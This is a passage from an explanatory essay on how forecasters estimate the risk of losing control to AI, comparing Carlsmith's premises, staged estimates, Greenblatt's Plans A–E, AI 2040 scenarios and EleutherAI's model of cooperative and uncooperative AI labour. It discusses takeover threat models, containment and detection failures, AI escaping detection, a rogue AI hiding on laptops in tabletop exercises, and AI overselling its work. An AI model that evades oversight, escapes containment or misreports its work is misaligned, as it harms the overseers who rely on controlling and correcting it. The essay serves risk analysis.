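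Adding up many ways for something to happen has the opposite effect. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, by TFD, describes how slightly overestimating each of many routes makes the total far too high. If ten mutually exclusive routes to disaster each have a 2% chance, the total is 20%, but a forecaster who feels uncomfortable going below 5% for any route will get 50%. TFD rarely sees anyone do this sum explicitly. More often, people just say that the case for something is disjunctive, which hides the overestimate.

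Carlsmith was aware of these problems and restated his argument in several forms. The shortest version has only three premises:

- developers will be able to build APS systems by 2070 (65%);
- aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy (35%);
- misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

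These probabilities multiply to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six premises. Carlsmith lowered his figure for alignment difficulty from 40% to 35% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems, and without those incentives fewer misaligned systems would look attractive enough to deploy.

The shorter version should give a total at least as high as the original, because it covers every catastrophe in which all six premises are true, plus any that happen without strong incentives. To be consistent, Carlsmith would have needed about 23% for the last premise instead of 20%. The difference is tiny next to his other uncertainties, but it is in the opposite direction from what the multiple-stage fallacy predicts.

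Carlsmith also wrote positive versions, which ask for the chance that each step saves humanity if the earlier ones haven't. With three steps, the answers are 35%, 65% and 80%, which give about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The six-step version also gives about 95%. The positive versions had to agree with the negative ones, because he got their probabilities by subtracting the negative ones from 100%. He doubted that these exercises did much to remove bias, since he had got used to thinking in terms of six premises. A better test would be to give different versions to different people who hadn't seen the argument.

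Other people's answers hint at what such a test might find. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and the superforecasters' total rose from 0.2% to 1% when they answered in a single step. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, gave answers that multiply to about 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. In all three cases the longer calculation gave the lower number. These gaps don't measure the bias precisely, because Kokotajlo's overall figure may include catastrophes that the premises don't cover, and multiplying medians can distort a group's view.

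Using as few steps as possible can also mislead. Carlsmith warns that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and asking for the conclusion directly hides all of them. A sensible compromise is to split a step when different evidence bears on each part. For example, whether developers will have strong reasons to build APS systems depends on economics, while whether governments could stop a rogue one depends on politics and computer security, so it makes sense to estimate them separately. If the same evidence would settle two steps, a forecaster who estimates them separately is likely to count it twice.

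### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

That is one of the charges in a dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. The estimate has five stages, each of which might save humanity if the earlier ones haven't.

| Stage | Chance that it saves humanity | Risk remaining |
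|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Superintelligent AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The Bulldog says the estimate avoids the multiple-stage fallacy because each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having failed. The review also points out that people can make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many claims an argument depends on.

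Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the same institute as Soares, agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful but thinks the Bulldog makes all three errors Yudkowsky described. His best example concerns the two alignment stages. The Bulldog expects more sophisticated methods to work partly because people can shape a system's drives through reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behaviour they want. But the third stage assumes that this kind of training has already failed, so Harms calls this argument double counting. He suggests merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success.

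Merging the two successive 70% chances into a single 91% chance leaves the total at 2.6%, but it makes the Bulldog's optimism easier to see. Two answers of 70% sound moderate, yet together they imply a 91% chance that developers will solve alignment in time and use the solution in every system that matters. If the Bulldog would have answered 80% when asked about both as a single question, the total would be 5.8%.

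Harms also objects to what the Bulldog calls "the outside view on each step", or relying on general uncertainty about a step instead of imagining the world in which it happens. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and somebody gives each year a 99% chance because that feels reasonable. The total chance of disaster is then 63%. But a world in which humanity has survived until 2093 probably has the problem under control, so the chance for that year should be far above 99%. This time the error makes the risk look too high. Estimates of how long containment will last have the same weakness if they assume a constant yearly risk.

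Finally, Harms lists disasters that the five stages leave out, such as deliberate misuse, a gradual loss of influence, and a single rogue system that holds humanity hostage while most others are aligned. The Bulldog does give disasters other than misalignment a separate chance of about 8%. Of these three examples, only the single rogue system belongs in a tree about humans losing control to AI systems against their wishes. Leaving it out is a real gap, because both of the Bulldog's alignment stages could succeed for nearly every system and still leave one that takes over.

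Failure at the earlier steps could move the later numbers in either direction. If ordinary training and every more sophisticated method have failed, alignment is probably very hard, and the systems may be good at hiding what they want, which would leave fewer near misses to alert anyone. But the systems might instead fail in obvious ways, which would make a shutdown more likely. The Bulldog expects incidents bigger than Chernobyl before any AI system could take over the world.

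Suppose the chance that more sophisticated methods succeed falls from 70% to 40%, the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 40%, and the chance that AI is unable to defeat humanity from 20% to 10%. The total risk rises to 8.7%. Harms thinks that the Bulldog, by the review's own standards, should be closer to the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk at about 10%. These three fairly modest changes nearly reach Ord's figure, so Harms and the Bulldog could disagree this much about the total without disagreeing greatly about any single stage.

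### What happens when the inputs are ranges

All these calculations use one number for each step, though most forecasters would rather give a range. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that using ranges changes the results a great deal. Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker.

Suppose a disaster requires two independent steps, and a forecaster thinks the probability of each step is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. There are four equally likely combinations.

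| | Second step 0.1 | Second step 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **First step 0.1** | 1% | 9% |
| **First step 0.9** | 9% | 81% |

The mean of the four combinations is 25%, the same as 0.5 × 0.5, but the median is 9%. Three of the four are below 10%, because one low number is enough to make the product low. The forecaster can therefore say both that the risk is 25% on average and that it is probably below 10%.

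Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord developed this method to explain how humans could be alone in the universe even if the average estimate implies many alien civilisations. Bates applied it to a version of Carlsmith's premises without the 2070 deadline. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times.

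About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world and gave a headline estimate of 1.6%. Combining the survey answers without allowing for uncertainty had given 18.7%.

Critics objected to the 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of the odds, not the mean or the median. The exact method is to convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply all 5,000 odds together, take the 5,000th root and convert the result back to a probability. Bates's computer couldn't take that root, so he used a close approximation. A geometric mean gives a lot of weight to very small risks. A single simulated risk of zero would have made the estimate zero, but that couldn't happen because Bates had changed answers of 0% to 1%. The ordinary mean of the simulated risks is about 9.7%, six times as high.

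For most decisions, the ordinary mean is the right figure. In the two-step example, a ticket that costs £15 and pays £100 if both steps happen is worth buying, because they will both happen 25% of the time on average. Somebody who used the median of 9% would turn it down. Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to pool different people's forecasts, and that any single figure hides the range, which was the main point of the essay. Some evidence suggests that the geometric mean of odds works well for pooling forecasts, but the simulation's 5,000 products are not forecasts that anybody made, since each may combine answers from six different people.

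Another problem is that mixing people's answers can lower the average risk. In the example with two reviewers, one gave both premises 10% and the other gave both 90%. Keeping each person's answers together gives an average risk of 41%, but picking each answer at random gives the table above, with an average of 25%. Random mixing separates the answers of consistent pessimists and consistent optimists, and a product is high only if every input is high. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are correlated. The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers are weak evidence that the inputs are correlated.

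The conclusion also depends on the conjunctive structure of Carlsmith's argument, in which every step must happen for the disaster to occur. If either of the two steps were enough, the four combinations would give risks of 19%, 91%, 91% and 99%. The mean would be 75% and the median 91%, so the same uncertainty about the inputs would make a high-risk world more likely. Bates tested a shorter version of the model, which gave somewhat fewer very low risks but was still conjunctive. Commenters argued that a forecaster who is unsure which structure is right should include disjunctive models as well, and that this would raise the estimate. Bates agreed that the structure needed more work, but wasn't sure that this would raise the risk of the catastrophe in the essay.

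It is also unclear what a "low-risk world" means here. The 5,000 results describe combinations of opinions, and Bates accepts that they show what the respondents believe. If half of the results are below 3%, that doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that the true risk is below 3%, because the respondents could all be wrong in the same direction.

The essay's practical advice holds up against most of these objections. Learning whether the risk is nearer to 1% or 80% would be much more useful than refining an average of 25%, because the two cases call for different policies. If the risk is high, it might make sense to give up much of the economic benefit of AI for safety. Bates found that the most useful question for distinguishing the two cases was whether a misaligned system's power would grow until it disempowered humanity. The self-described experts thought humans would fail to stop such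 a system about three times in four, while the other respondents thought the odds were roughly even. That difference accounted for almost all of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates. Similarly, differing confidence in containment explains much of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

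## Trees that start from scenarios, and models without branches

How far anyone can trust containment depends on the circumstances. A company with ten years to test its safeguards has better prospects than one that is three months ahead of a rival, and the same goes for alignment. A forecaster can therefore start with the circumstances: list the ways the next few years might go, estimate how likely each one is, and then estimate the chance of losing control in each. The total is a weighted average:

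P(loss) = P(S₁) × P(loss | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(loss | S₂) + …

The scenarios S₁, S₂ and so on must cover every possibility without overlapping, but no events have to be independent. Like the fork between hard and easy alignment in the previous section, the split into scenarios puts a common cause at the start of the tree. In these trees, that cause is usually political will. A government willing to accept a long slowdown will probably also fund monitoring and alignment research, so all the safeguards improve together.

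### Greenblatt's five plans

The best-known list of this kind runs from Plan A to Plan E, with less political will and less lead time for safety work at each step. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The other risks in the table, and all the weights, are illustrative round numbers, not Greenblatt's.

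| Plan | Chance of this plan | Takeover risk | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong international cooperation buys about 10 years | 10% | 7% | 0.7 points |
| B: the US government secures a lead of 1–3 years | 10% | 15% | 1.5 points |
| C: the leading company spends its own lead of 2–9 months on safety | 25% | 30% | 7.5 points |
| D: a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
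| E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 15% | 75% | 11.3 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **41%** |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total from 41% to about 37%, while moving them to Plan C lowers it only to 39%. The total stays between 7% and 75% whatever the weights are.

The middle rows affect the total more than the figures at either end. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's 7% and 75% and the weights in the table could still arrive at any total from about 17% to 68%, depending on where between 7% and 75% they put the risks for B, C and D.

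Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. The table shows why that might be right. Cutting the risk under Plan D from 50% to 40% lowers the total risk by four percentage points, while eliminating all the risk under Plan A lowers it by less than one. But shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A also lowers the total by about four, so the choice depends on which change is easier to bring about.

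If takeover means the same as loss of control, the three-branch formula gives a rough check on the two published figures. Setting a = 0.8, h = 0.3 and c = 0.5 gives a risk of 7%. With h at 0.3, no values of a and c can give 75%, because 30% of misaligned systems would be harmless even if alignment and containment always failed, which limits the risk to 70%. A 75% risk under Plan E therefore requires that at most a quarter of misalignment is harmless. The superforecasters thought three-quarters of it was harmless, which would limit the risk to 25% however little anyone tried to prevent it, unless h is much lower in a careless world.

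### The plans in AI 2040

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, published a similar set of scenarios called *AI 2040*. It describes at length how the United States and China might agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and more briefly what else they might do. The group recommends the deal but does not predict that it will happen.

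Its plan letters don't quite match Greenblatt's. Plan D is an all-out race, and there is no Plan E. Under Plan C the United States gives up a few months of its lead to allow modest regulation, and under Plan B it also tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage. Plan A is the deal, and Plan S shuts down development altogether.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo by 80,000 Hours, includes the group's estimate of a 5–20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, happens. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Under current race conditions, he thinks loss of control is more likely than not. The 15% isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 7%, because a catastrophe need not be an AI takeover.

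If the risk were 60% in every future without Plan A, the total risk would be about 58% if Plan A had a 5% chance of happening and 51% if it had a 20% chance.

### Scenarios that run into one another

Plans like these can easily turn into one another, which makes it hard to assign each future to a single scenario. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. Most start in a race, a few months before AI research becomes fully automatic. Three or four exercises ended with a rogue AI hiding on other people's laptops and an international agreement, made because of that AI, that had shut down most data centres. A secret government project was still running on smuggled chips. Such a future starts as Plan D, passes through something like Plan S and may be heading for Plan A.

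Plans could also change in the other direction, from Plan A to Plan S. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Soares, who doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch. One commenter on the scenario suggests a version in between, which would let research on better algorithms continue and rely on heavy restrictions on computing power. The commenter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years.

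A forecaster can deal with this by defining each scenario by a single fact, such as the policy in force when the first superintelligence is ready. The race that ends in a shutdown then has one place in the tree. However, each scenario now contains very different histories, and the forecaster has to average the risk over them.

The exercises are weak evidence about the risks. About ten games began with the United States and China already interested in a deal, and those went much better on average. But whoever played the AI systems decided whether they were aligned, so the results can't show how often alignment would succeed. The exercises are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail. In roughly two games, governments restricted computing power without making research transparent, and made little progress on alignment for several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and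 misaligned AI took over.

Comparing the risks of different scenarios has a subtler problem, because worlds where people choose a slowdown may differ in other ways from worlds where they don't. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Without a slowdown, the risk is 60% if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy, and a slowdown halves the risk in both cases. Hard alignment problems cause more frightening incidents, so people choose a slowdown in 40% of the hard worlds but only 10% of the easy ones.

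| | Share of these worlds in which alignment is hard | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds that slow down | 80% | 26% |
| Worlds that don't | 40% | 36% |

In this example, a slowdown halves the risk wherever people try it, but comparing the rows in the last column makes the reduction look like a little over a quarter. The gap between two plans can also exaggerate what a plan achieves. If only unusually competent governments manage to slow down, for instance, their worlds would have been safer anyway. Starting the tree with political will makes one common cause explicit, but every row still combines worlds where alignment is easy with worlds where it is hard.

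### The AI Safety Camp tree

Herrington's interactive tree, which a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp built in 2026, also starts from scenarios but sorts them by the source of the danger. The first fork is whether AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely. If it does, the next fork is whether most of the danger comes from several AI systems or a single dominant one. The branch for a dominant system splits on whether the system has an internal model of how its actions could cause a catastrophe and, if it has one, whether it expects the catastrophe.

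Users estimate the probability of each scenario and the probability of doom if it happens. For example, a user might think there is an 80% chance that AI adds to the danger. If it does, the user sees a 40% chance of a single dominant system, with a 50% risk of doom, and a 60% chance of several systems, with a 20% risk. If AI doesn't add to the danger, the user puts the risk at 1%.

P(doom) = 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2) + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 26%

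Users can change the deadline and the outcome, so they could use the same tree to estimate the probability of losing control of AI. They can also compare two people's answers to find the disagreements that matter most. Agreeing on one number can sometimes move two people's totals further apart. For example, if a pessimist is more hopeful than an optimist about worlds with several AI systems, adopting the optimist's number for those worlds makes the pessimist's total even more pessimistic.

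The designers describe the branches as both independent and mutually exclusive, but in probability theory they can't be both. If one branch rules out another, learning that the first has happened lowers the chance of the second to zero, so the two are dependent. The branches' probabilities can still be added, because that requires only mutual exclusivity.

It is less clear whether the scenarios exclude one another. A dominant system is one that affects the risk more than all the others combined, but it isn't obvious whether the 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face incident would count as one system or many. A contest between several systems could also end with one of them dominant, and the user would have to decide which stage counts. The first fork is harder still to settle, because nobody can observe whether AI has made a catastrophe more likely overall. If a war breaks out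 in a world where AI is widespread, people may never agree on whether the war would have happened without AI.

The team wanted a structure that people with very different views could accept, so it avoided forks that presuppose a theory of how AI will develop. As a result, no fork concerns how hard alignment is or how well containment works, and users have to judge both themselves before they enter a risk of 50% for a dominant system. But the exercise led the team to take more seriously the possibility that powerful, well-aligned systems could cause a disaster by mistake. The three-branch tree has no loss branch for such a disaster because it counts successful alignment as human control.

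### Pathways that overlap

Some researchers prefer overlapping categories to mutually exclusive ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish four ways a disaster could begin, which can interact: misaligned AI acting by itself, people misusing AI, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes developers to deploy too early. They also describe three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment) that may also overlap. They give no probability of extinction and argue that multiplying the same few factors for every pathway would obscure how much the pathways differ.

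A forecaster who wants a number can still use overlapping pathways by counting each combination separately. Suppose misalignment contributes to disasters in 10% of futures, reckless competition in 12%, and both in 8%.

| Cause of the disaster | Share of futures |
|---|---|
| Misalignment without reckless competition | 2% |
| Reckless competition without misalignment | 4% |
| Both | 8% |
| **Either or both** | **14%** |

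Treating the two causes as independent would give 20.8%, because it puts the overlap at only 1.2%. The table doesn't assume independence, but the forecaster has to estimate the overlap directly. Four pathways have 15 combinations, and few people could estimate all of them sensibly.

Sienicki and Sienicki also require separate evidence for each step from a first failure to a permanent loss. If an AI system breaks into a company's servers, that shows the first step is possible, but it gives little evidence of whether the damage would spread or whether people could recover. They describe the underlying problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can do to prevent harm from it. Both change over time and neither has an agreed unit, so they use the gap as shorthand and don't try to calculate it.

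### EleutherAI's model

The research group EleutherAI has tried to calculate something similar in *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, using a model with no scenarios or branches. In the model, two kinds of AI labour compete to shape the next generation of systems. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct future systems, while uncooperative labour makes this harder. Each kind tends to produce more of itself.

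The result depends mainly on a few rates:

- how well each kind of labour reproduces itself, which EleutherAI assumes is equal in its central estimate;
- leakage, meaning how often cooperative development produces uncooperative behaviour by accident;
- how much misbehaviour people and cooperative AI can detect, and how fast they fix it;
- how quickly new ways of escaping detection appear, either on purpose or because AI systems are getting more complicated.

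With the central estimates, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of AI labour, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high-risk, though it admits that threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The 25% is a share of the work, not a probability of losing control, so it can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 75% or Carlsmith's 10.4%. To get a probability, a forecaster would have to run the model many times with different inputs, count the runs that end in takeover, and trust the ranges used for the inputs.

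Any one of three changes would bring the share just under 10%: leakage at half the central estimate, uncooperative systems that are about 30% worse than cooperative ones at reproducing themselves, or detection and repair that are three to six times as effective. EleutherAI considers all three plausible, along with changes that lead to takeover. Among the latter, higher leakage or faster-spreading uncooperative systems matter more than better evasion. EleutherAI concludes that developers are investing far too little in safety.

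A much simpler model with made-up numbers shows why small changes can have such large effects. Let u be the uncooperative share of the work. In each generation, a fraction l of the cooperative work becomes uncooperative, and correction removes a fraction k(1 − u)² of the uncooperative work. The factor 1 − u is squared because cooperative labour both builds the monitors and makes the repairs.

Change in u = l(1 − u) − k(1 − u)²u

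With k at 40% and a small uncooperative share to begin with, the outcome depends on leakage as follows.

| Leakage per generation | Where the uncooperative share settles |
|---|---|
| 3.75% | 10.5% |
| 7.5% | 25% |
| 9% | 34% |
| 11% | 100% |

Raising leakage from 7.5% to 9% increases the uncooperative share somewhat, but at 11% correction can never catch up and the share rises to 100%. Even with leakage at 7.5%, a shock that pushed the share above 75% would lead to the same result, because too little cooperative labour would be left to reverse the rise. This version overstates how much correction helps, since doubling k does as much good as halving leakage, while in the full model detection and repair must improve much more than that to have the same effect.

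### What the model means for trees

The three-branch tree puts alignment before containment, but the EleutherAI model doesn't. Leakage is a failure of alignment and correction is a form of containment, but aligned systems do much of the correcting, and correction keeps later systems aligned. A forecaster estimating c on the assumption that alignment has failed must first decide how badly it failed, because containing a workforce that is 5% uncooperative is very different from containing one that is 60% uncooperative.

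EleutherAI also expects people to hand over control through a long process that they have to manage throughout, unlike the deliberate handover that Redwood Research recommends, and not at a single moment. This process can still fail quickly. EleutherAI measures time by the growth of AI labour, starting when AI doubles the speed of AI development. In the median failing run, the uncooperative share passes 20% once AI labour has grown tenfold, which would take about 1.4 years at the current growth rate. In the fastest failures, it takes about five months.

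The objection is to treating alignment and containment as successive steps, each with its own fixed probability. It is still reasonable to give a probability for the final outcome, because in 2070 humans will either have the decisive say or not, even if nobody can say when they lost it. The objection is strong for a period when AI systems do most of the work on their successors, but weaker now, while people still direct that work.

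The model's biggest weakness, as EleutherAI itself points out, is its assumption that all misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems, which isn't true today. If only a fraction ever does, the uncooperative share stays small. Much misbehaviour also has nothing to do with power, and humans might comfortably keep control even if a quarter of AI labour oversold its work. In terms of the three-branch tree, the model leaves out h.

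Other simplifications could make the model too optimistic. Some uncooperative systems may be much better than others at passing on their traits, and the best of them could dominate even if the average one spreads slowly. The model also holds leakage constant, though careful developers might reduce it and careless ones increase it. EleutherAI thinks its own model lets leakage change too little, and that the earlier scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, lets it change too much.

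Some of the inputs can be measured. Researchers can learn how much misbehaviour earlier tests missed by testing old models with new methods. EleutherAI expected newer tests to find more, and found some support for this in the documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. It therefore wants developers to keep old models and old tests. Falling rates of observed misbehaviour would be encouraging but not conclusive, because every safe run of the model has an unsafe one that looks almost the same.

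### One incident in three kinds of model

The Hugging Face attack counts differently in each of these methods. In the three-branch tree, it lowers c, because isolation and monitoring failed. In the EleutherAI model, it is evidence about leakage and how much misbehaviour people can detect. In a scenario-first tree, it makes the risk under a race look higher, but it may also make governments more willing to slow down.

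In the table of Greenblatt's plans, suppose the attack raises the risk under Plan D from 50% to 55%, and the political reaction moves five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. The total goes from 41.0% to 40.6%, so someone who looked only at the total would think nothing had happened. A forecaster with a single number for containment would probably have reported a higher risk and missed the political reaction.

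The scenario-first tree has this advantage because it doesn't split up the technical questions within each row. It doesn't explain why Plan D should carry a 50% risk, and two people could agree on that figure even if one expects alignment to fail and the other expects containment to fail. Estimating a, h and c separately for each plan would show the difference, but it would require 15 estimates instead of five. The EleutherAI model could then help with the rows in which AI systems do most of the research, where a and c are hardest to separate. It can't help with the weights, because it doesn't include governments, which might call a halt.
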